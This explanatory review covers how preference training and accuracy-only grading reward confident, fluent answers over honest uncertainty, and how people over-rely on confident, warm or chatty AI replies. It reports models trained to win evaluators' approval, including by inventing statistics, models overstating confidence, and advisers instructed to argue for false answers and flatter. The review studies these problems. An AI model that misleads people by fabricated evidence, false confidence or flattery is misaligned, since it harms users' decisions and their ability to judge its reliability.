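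These comparisons don't prove that raters disliked the hedges. Hedged answers may have lost more often because they were worse answers, as they were in Zhou and colleagues' test of the nine models. The reward-model test is better here because it changed the wording and left out the answer. Together the two tests make a bias against hedges likely, but neither gives a good estimate of its size. Zhou and colleagues add that training directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, would still pick up the bias.

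### Convincing raters without better answers

A preference for plain wording would matter less if raters could still recognise wrong answers. Wen and colleagues measured whether preference training made wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could compare correctness with approval.

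The researchers trained small models, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), in three ways. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about stories like those in the task, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and pick the better one. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which imitated how the human evaluators tended to check code. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced the answer or program.

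After training, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two reading experiments and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness hardly changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved many more of its answers afterwards.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
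| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model contradicted itself less often in its arguments and made up more believable evidence. In one case it invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its programs were harder to read, and even wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the effect.

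That reward was more flawed than the paper disclosed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered. The reward models never saw the stories. In their own runs of the original setup, the model answered "A" nearly every time or "B" nearly every time. Neither it nor the reward model had any way to determine which answer was right.

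Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with a newer model, prompted it to reason first, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the story as before, its accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike the original model, though, it didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the other reading experiment, or the programming experiment, where the code also cut off about a third of the problems.

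The critique makes Wen and colleagues' figures a poor guide to how much ordinary preference training misleads people. When the reward model can see the evidence, being right may be the easiest way to score well. But the flawed experiment resembles the toy model with $v$ close to zero, because the reward model could not check the answer and training improved the argument instead. A rater judging advice about an unfamiliar law or a rare illness may be in much the same position, even though developers don't deliberately hide the story from a reward model. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

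### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can encourage a model to sound too sure if it rewards only right answers. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

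Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors. Grammar and spelling follow patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. The researchers' proof links writing to the simpler task of telling valid statements from false ones. Under certain conditions, a pretrained model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging an even mix of valid and false statements. For facts with no pattern, its error rate when writing should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

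Later training can reduce these errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training has made models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They attribute the remaining errors to how developers test models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" however small $p$ is. A model that guessed the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would average about 3 points and state about 997 false dates, yet it would outscore a model that admitted ignorance each time. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit.

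Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a change that makes a model more honest can make it look worse. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

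Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only when a model is more than $t$ confident, a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.75. A model that answers ten questions with a 60% chance on each expects six right and four wrong, for a score of 6 - 12 = -6. It would do better to say "I don't know" ten times and score zero. With an 80% chance on each, it expects 8 - 6 = 2 points and should answer.

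Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined to reply if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered every model's accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated a one-point penalty, the method raised every model's score. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

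Stating a penalty for wrong answers tests whether a model can hold back when told to, but users usually need it to do so without being told. Few people who ask about a deposit add that they want an answer only if it is 75% likely to be right. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation. The right penalty also depends on the use, since a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load can do more harm than an invented acronym. A choice between answering and declining leaves out most of the ways people express doubt, such as giving a range, omitting a detail they are unsure of or asking a clarifying question.

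### Rewarding honest confidence

The same incentive can act directly in training. For mathematics, coding and other tasks whose answers a computer can check, developers often replace human approval with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the rater who can't check the answer, but it still rewards guessing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that such a reward will produce an overconfident model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning tends to give calibrated confidence, whereas several methods that optimise a reward lead to overconfidence.

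Researchers have responded by making confidence part of the reward. In a method that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes, the model states an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right, and training scores both. One suitable score subtracts the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2,$$

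where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of the squared gap over many answers is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

For the earlier answer with a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 95% gives an expected squared gap of $0.3 \times 0.05^2 + 0.7 \times 0.95^2$, or about 0.63, and an expected reward of 0.30 - 0.63 = -0.33. A stated confidence of 30% gives an expected squared gap of 0.21 and an expected reward of 0.09, the highest possible for that answer. The model also can't gain by deliberately choosing a bad answer and giving it a low probability. When the stated probability matches the true chance $p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the answer most likely to be right still gets the highest expected reward.

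*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer, and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. All these methods depend on checking whether an answer was right, so they are easiest to apply where checking is easy. They offer much less for personal advice or predictions about a patient's health in ten years, where raters are also most likely to judge an answer by how it sounds. If developers follow calibration training with preference training, raters who dislike hedges could also undo some of the improvement.

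### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

Calibration now varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and those that used more reasoning effort generally did better, but newer models didn't always, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and gave its actual chance of being right as its confidence.

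Models often report high confidence even when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering systems from six companies. In a version of the test that buried the relevant evidence, the systems gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with more than 80% confidence and only 15 with less than 50%. When OpenAI's model reported at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it wasn't.

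The gap can be much larger on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Some of this overconfidence probably comes from the selection, because a model that picks the problems it rates most promising will pick many whose chances it has overestimated. Settling about one in ten open research problems is still remarkable, and it shows that a very capable model can judge its own limits poorly.

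*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found a problem besides overconfidence when it tested six leading models on the narrow task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether a given answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently surer than others, so stated confidence mostly reflected which model had answered. The task was unusual, and models may judge their own answers better on questions of fact.

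In all four studies, the researchers asked for a level of confidence. People who ask a chatbot about a rental deposit seldom do, and the chatbot may write "Your landlord has 30 days" even when, if asked, it would rate that answer only 60% likely to be correct.

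## Experiments on confident, fluent and conversational answers

Experimenters study how people judge an answer such as "Your landlord has 30 days" by varying how confident, long, fluent or conversational the wording is. Some ask participants how likely the answer is to be right, and others let them choose between acting on it and looking it up.

### What an ordinary explanation tells users

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its uncertainty to readers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so for the multiple-choice questions the researchers recorded the probability of the letter the model chose. For trivia,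 they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". They then picked about 350 questions for each model, spread across different levels of these probabilities. The models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and perfect judgement scores 1.

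| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers to doubt, and their explanations passed on very little of it. Participants also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. To measure this, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and compared each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

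$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose someone gives 90% to 20 answers, of which 11 are right, and 50% to another 20, of which 9 are right. The gaps are 35 and 5 points, and the calibration error is 20 points. With GPT-3.5, participants' error was about 29 points. It was the same for people who thought they knew a topic well as for people who didn't.

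Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may write overconfident explanations partly because they state the answer first. Once a model has written "The answer is C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C. A model that gave C a probability of only 46% could still write an explanation that expresses no doubt.

### Sure, unsure and long-winded answers

In a second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of each answer. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. One question was what two carts have in common just after one runs into the other and sticks to it, and the answer is their velocity. Some participants read that the model was sure of this answer, while others read that it was somewhat sure or not sure.

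The researchers spread the versions evenly over the questions, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. With all three models, participants' confidence was still highest for "sure", lower for "somewhat sure" and lowest for "not sure".

Participants were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in bare statements of the answer. Long explanations were typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and bare statements were typically nine. The extra words didn't help participants spot errors. On the scale where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

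Some of the extra words were misleading. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to be unsure about the carts, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together. A model told to hedge may make up a reason for uncertainty.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The natural remedy is for a model to sound sure only when its internal confidence is high. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with data from the second experiment, keeping only the responses where the wording the participant happened to see matched the model's internal confidence on that question. In those responses, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read ordinary explanations.

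Their decisions were no better, though. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Better wording helped them recognize when to doubt the model, but they didn't have better answers of their own.

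*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result with logic puzzles. Each of the 184 participants received advice with well-calibrated confidence scores and advice with miscalibrated ones. The calibrated scores improved decision accuracy by 20%, compared with 2% for the miscalibrated scores, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. The tasks probably explain much of the contrast with Steyvers and colleagues' result, because people who doubt the advice on a logic puzzle can work through it again, while people who never learned the physics of collisions can only guess.

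A model's internal confidence is also an imperfect guide to which of its answers are wrong, even when that confidence is well calibrated on average. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated system that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the system would have to withhold so many doubtful answers that it lost more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it would give roughly 37 right and 2 wrong, and withhold 38 right and 23 wrong.

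If the system hedged those 61 answers instead of withholding them, about 62% of the hedged answers would be right, so a user who discarded every hedged answer would lose more good answers than bad ones. A hedge from such a system is useful as a prompt to check the answer, so it helps much less when the user can't check. More recent methods don't remove the problem. The same paper cites a 2024 result by Farquhar and colleagues, whose confidence measure averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, hardly better than the 0.75 to 0.78 of the models that Steyvers and colleagues used.

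### Misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt

In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment with miscalibrated confidence scores, participants were more likely to accept the system's advice when it showed high confidence, even if the advice was wrong. They were more likely to reject correct advice when the system showed low confidence. A badly calibrated system can therefore cause both overreliance and underreliance in the same person within a few minutes.

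Fregosi and colleagues also found that participants rated the system as more useful when its confidence was well calibrated, and also when its confidence was high. A company that wanted better usefulness ratings could therefore improve its product's calibration or, far more easily, raise the confidence numbers it displays.

Most users would probably not notice that a system is overconfident. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared participants who used an overconfident system with others who used a well-calibrated one. The rate of misuse, or reliance on wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident system and 28% with the well-calibrated one. Only 26% of those who used the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups,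 so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on misuse.

### Confident phrases in other languages

Most of this research is in English, and speakers of some languages usually express more doubt than speakers of others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include in each answer a phrase expressing a degree of certainty, and classified these phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

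The models' phrasing largely followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, such as "I think", while 80% were strong in Mandarin and 42% in English. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whichever phrases they used, so a reader could not judge the accuracy of their answers by how sure they sounded.

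The researchers measured reliance with a trivia game. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, who played in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
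| GPT-4o's answers with strong phrases that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strong phrases that participants relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| The two rates multiplied | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row shows an estimate of how often a person who sees a strong phrase would rely on a wrong answer. For the smallest Llama model, the estimate ranges from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

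The same participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. That makes sense if hedging is customary in Japanese, since a phrase that speakers use out of habit is weak evidence of doubt. A developer who tested a hedge on English speakers and then translated it into Japanese could easily overestimate how much it would warn people.

The multiplied figures call for some caution because they combine reliance on geography trivia with error rates from a different test, which covers school and professional subjects. They also leave out how often a model uses strong phrases. GPT-4o used them in at most 41% of its Japanese answers, compared with 53% of its German ones, so the overall danger to Japanese speakers may be smaller than the last row suggests. Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the trivia game because the models hardly ever hedged in it.

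### Fluent answers that are false

A well-written reply can also be persuasive without expressing confidence. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated the two equally highly, and the university's headline describes them as equally credible.

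A tie like this between a fluent system that is wrong and a curt one that is right could arise in two ways. Users may not have noticed the errors or cared about the style, in which case every combination of style and truth would get about the same score. Or they may have marked the system down for its errors and up for its prose by about the same amount. On an invented ten-point scale, fluent and true answers might then score 7, curt and true 6, fluent and false 6, and curt and false 5. Users in this second case can detect some errors, but a company could raise its ratings as much by polishing its chatbot's sentences as by correcting its facts. In both cases, the equal ratings would not show which system was right.

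### Chatty and warm answers

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State varied how conversational a chatbot was. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, and it replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational.

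Liao and Sundar also divided participants into groups with different ways to check the reply. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Another had to click a verification button before continuing, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no way to check. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

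People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, so the optional button alone can't show that checking made them sceptical. The compulsory button is a fairer test because the researchers decided who would check. A bigger limitation is that every reply in the experiment was false, so the results don't show whether a conversational manner also made true replies more credible. They also don't distinguish people who learned to spot errors from people who became suspicious of everything after clicking the button.

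Warmth also seems to increase reliance. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, found that people relied on a reply significantly more often when it began with "I'm happy to help!" than when the same reply came without it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. A warm manner made them agree with wrong answers more often. Checking depended on the person, and some participants always checked while others never did. If that is typical, the people who clicked Liao and Sundar's optional button may mostly be those who would have checked anyway, and the people who most need a check may be the least likely to use it.

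Not every friendly manner has this effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave participants a difficult quiz and found that they were less susceptible to a chatbot's false statements when it was polite. Politeness, warmth and a conversational manner may have different effects. A polite chatbot can still be formal and can leave the user room to disagree.

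### Why wording changes what people believe

One explanation is that people treat confidence as a sign of competence. This is often sensible with other people, because a colleague who is certain and wrong damages their reputation, and most of us learn to save "I'm certain" for things we know. A chatbot has no reputation to lose in the conversation, but its users may still read its confidence the same way. That confidence can be informative, since the confident answers in *Relying on the Unreliable* were wrong less often than the hedged ones. But people can't tell from the wording whether a model's strong phrases are a slightly useful sign of accuracy, as with GPT-4o, or no sign at all, as with Llama 3.1.

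Psychologists have long known that people are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to take in, perhaps because familiar things are easy to take in and often true. This may explain the Radboud result. It doesn't explain why long explanations inspired more confidence than nine-word statements, since nine words are easier to read than a hundred. In that case, people may have used the number of words to roughly estimate the number of reasons. Steyvers and colleagues think their participants read the explanations superficially, and they mention research on peer review in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive even when they contained the same information.

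If ease of reading matters most, a chatbot that writes short, clear sentences should be the most convincing, but if the amount of text matters most, a rambling one should be. An experiment that varied length and readability separately could distinguish these two explanations.

Liao and Sundar base their explanation on people's beliefs about machines. Many people assume that machines lack intuition and can't make subjective judgements, which researchers call the negative machine heuristic. This assumption makes people wary, but a conversational manner weakened it in the experiment. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user because it addresses their particular question. Other people trust chatbots because they assume that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. A conversational health assistant could benefit from both assumptions by seeming both objective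 and attentive.

Liao and Sundar varied the chatbot's manner, so they have good evidence that manner affected both the wariness and the credibility ratings. They have weaker evidence that credibility rose because wariness fell, since they didn't vary wariness separately. Credibility may also have risen because the chatty replies were more pleasant to read.

### When sounding sure costs trust

If people use confidence as a cue to competence, they should sometimes discount it, as they do with a colleague who is certain about everything. Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, describes a small experiment in which three students at Aalborg University in Denmark saw this happen. For their master's thesis, the students asked 24 people 20 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as music, health and physics. A chatbot gave either confident or uncertain answers, and called itself either "I" or "the system".

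Confident answers raised trust on average, especially in the chatbot's competence, and participants more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it sounded sure. But some became suspicious, particularly when it gave no support for its claims. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one participant said. Others thought the chatbot seemed more honest when it admitted doubt. Many checked the answers against Google's top search result, which was also provided, and often trusted Google more even when the two agreed. The thesis had only 24 participants, too few to show how common such suspicion is.

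The *REL-A.I.* experiments are larger and show that people also judge a phrase by what else the system has said. In one, 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. They saw a geography question and the opening of the agent's reply, but not the answer, and decided whether to rely on the agent's answer or look it up later. They won points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up.

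Each agent began 20 of its 30 replies with moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's". The other ten began with strong phrases for the confident agent and hedges for the unconfident one. The last row of the table combines the rates, weighted by the number of replies of each kind.

| Share of replies relied on | Confident agent | Unconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong phrases | 95.2% | none used |
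| Moderate phrases | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Hedges | none used | 9.6% |
| All 30 replies | 66.7% | 41.5% |

People relied on the same moderate phrases less when they came from the confident agent, with a difference of 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's". That phrase sounds doubtful to someone who has just read "I'm certain" several times, but confident after several uses of "maybe".

How much people rely on a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" depends on how the system usually talks, which complicates the idea of matching a model's words to its confidence. Two systems could both use the phrase only when they had a 70% chance of being right, and people would still rely on it to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues point out that the usual measures of calibration don't account for this. People also rely more on answers about calculation-heavy subjects such as maths than on answers about law or philosophy,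 so a phrase that works well for one subject may not work for another.

The contrast effect is small, however, compared with the overall advantage of sounding sure. Participants relied on about two thirds of the confident agent's replies and about two fifths of the unconfident agent's. They rated the confident agent's competence at 3.35 out of 5 and the unconfident agent's at 2.45. Although they had not seen any answers from either agent, 74% were willing to play another round of questions with the confident one and 39.8% with the unconfident one.

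## Experiments on whether people notice that a system is wrong

People who misjudge one of a chatbot's answers may judge later ones better after seeing how often it is wrong. Many experiments on wording can't test this because their participants saw only one reply or never learned which replies were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people consult the same adviser five times and measured whether they learned how reliable it was.

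### Advisers with good and bad records

In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the water (it falls). The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

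Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor" and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to give false information. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students didn't learn the correct answers.

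| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched on the fifth, with feedback | Switched on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had just been wrong four times persuaded as many students as one that had been right four times. With feedback the record mattered, but 61% of students still followed the adviser that had never been right. Students had been very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% on average would have switched their answer anyway.

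### Noticing errors without distrusting the adviser

Students who got no feedback noticed some of the errors. They estimated that the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the other two. They were also harder to persuade of false answers during the first four conversations, which covered questions they had felt sure about. But on the fifth question they followed all three advisers about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

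When students who got feedback were asked how likely they would be to follow the advice of the adviser that was never right in a real situation, they answered 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% had just followed it. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for wrong answers, but the students thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

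### When a good record misleads

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The adviser got either all or none of the first four questions right. The fifth question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. About half the students saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer instead of having a conversation.

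| Gave up a correct answer | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, adviser always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, adviser never right before | 21% | 48% |
| One-line message, adviser always right before | 25% | 19% |
| One-line message, adviser never right before | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 48% of students. The 10-point gap between it and the adviser with the perfect record could easily be due to chance. Conversations persuaded more students than one-line messages did, so the adviser's arguments had an effect apart from its record.

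The 67% measures overreliance because these students gave up correct answers, even though students with feedback followed a helpful model far more often than an unhelpful one. Still, a student who weighed the evidence could reasonably have switched. The feedback had shown the students that the adviser was right on all four questions, while they themselves had been confidently wrong on two of them. Even when participants in these experiments were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong.

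Trust based on good evidence can still lead to a mistake if the system changes. Here the researchers changed the adviser's behaviour without warning. A chatbot's accuracy can also shift after an update, or when a user moves to a subject it handles badly.

### Comparing AI with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of adviser had to argue for positions the researchers assigned. On the first four questions, the advisers were right either every time or half the time. Everyone who received advice also got feedback.

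Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of cases and with human advisers in 65%. GPT-5 already led on the first question, before either adviser had a track record. Among people who initially disagreed with the adviser, GPT-5 persuaded 83% and humans persuaded 50%. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show that the record made a difference.

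One possible reason is that the human advisers often couldn't explain even a right answer well. When they argued for a right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as the claim that helium makes a balloon defy gravity, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. These results compare an AI with strangers recruited as advisers, so they don't show whether people would follow a chatbot over their doctor.

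Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Most of their results fit this conclusion, but it may be a little too strong. When they compared questions on which GPT-5 was equally likely to be arguing for the truth, it persuaded 74% of people at first and 90% after a perfect record. They hadn't planned that comparison, and other versions of it gave weaker results.

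### Prior confidence and flattery

Jones and colleagues used all four experiments to estimate how often an LLM would change the mind of someone who disagreed with it. People with little confidence in their own answer had almost no protection against false advice.

| Confidence in original answer | Original answer was right | Original answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

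People who were 50% confident in their answer were as easy to talk out of a right answer as a wrong one. Those who were 90% confident were somewhat harder to talk out of a right answer than a wrong one, but people seldom ask a chatbot about something they are 90% sure of. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, while those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

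Of the 14 conversation features the researchers examined, flattery was most closely linked to persuasion. When the adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, which is equivalent to persuading 71% of people instead of 50%. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. Experiments that vary agreeableness directly give better evidence of its effects.

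### Giving up "I don't know"

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had to choose one of two answers. Outside the laboratory, people who doubt both their own knowledge and the chatbot's can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline when AI advice is available.

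Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was wrong about these details almost every time. In the last experiment, its answer appeared automatically beside every question.

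| Experiment | People | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live advice on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded advice on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Recorded advice, confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| Recorded advice, no confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| Recorded advice shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

The table's headcounts for the last three experiments include participants who had money at stake, but its percentages do not. Among participants with no money at stake, accuracy averaged 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it across the experiments. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions people would have left blank. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

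Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for AI advice less often when they had the choice, and their accuracy with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. They still rarely declined to answer with AI. In the experiment with 843 people, those with money at stake said "I don't know" 8% of the time with AI and 41% without it. Counting accuracy as a share of all six questions, people with AI lost about 6 cents a question on average, and people without it lost about half a cent. Stakes larger than 10 cents might have a larger effect.

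### Why the researchers made the systems fail

If the film advice had been right, following it would have been sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" responses would simply have meant that people had learned the answers. To rule that out, Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people seldom write about online and that the model was therefore likely to invent. Jones and colleagues instructed their adviser for a similar reason. By controlling when it was right, they could separate the effect of its record from the effect of its current argument.

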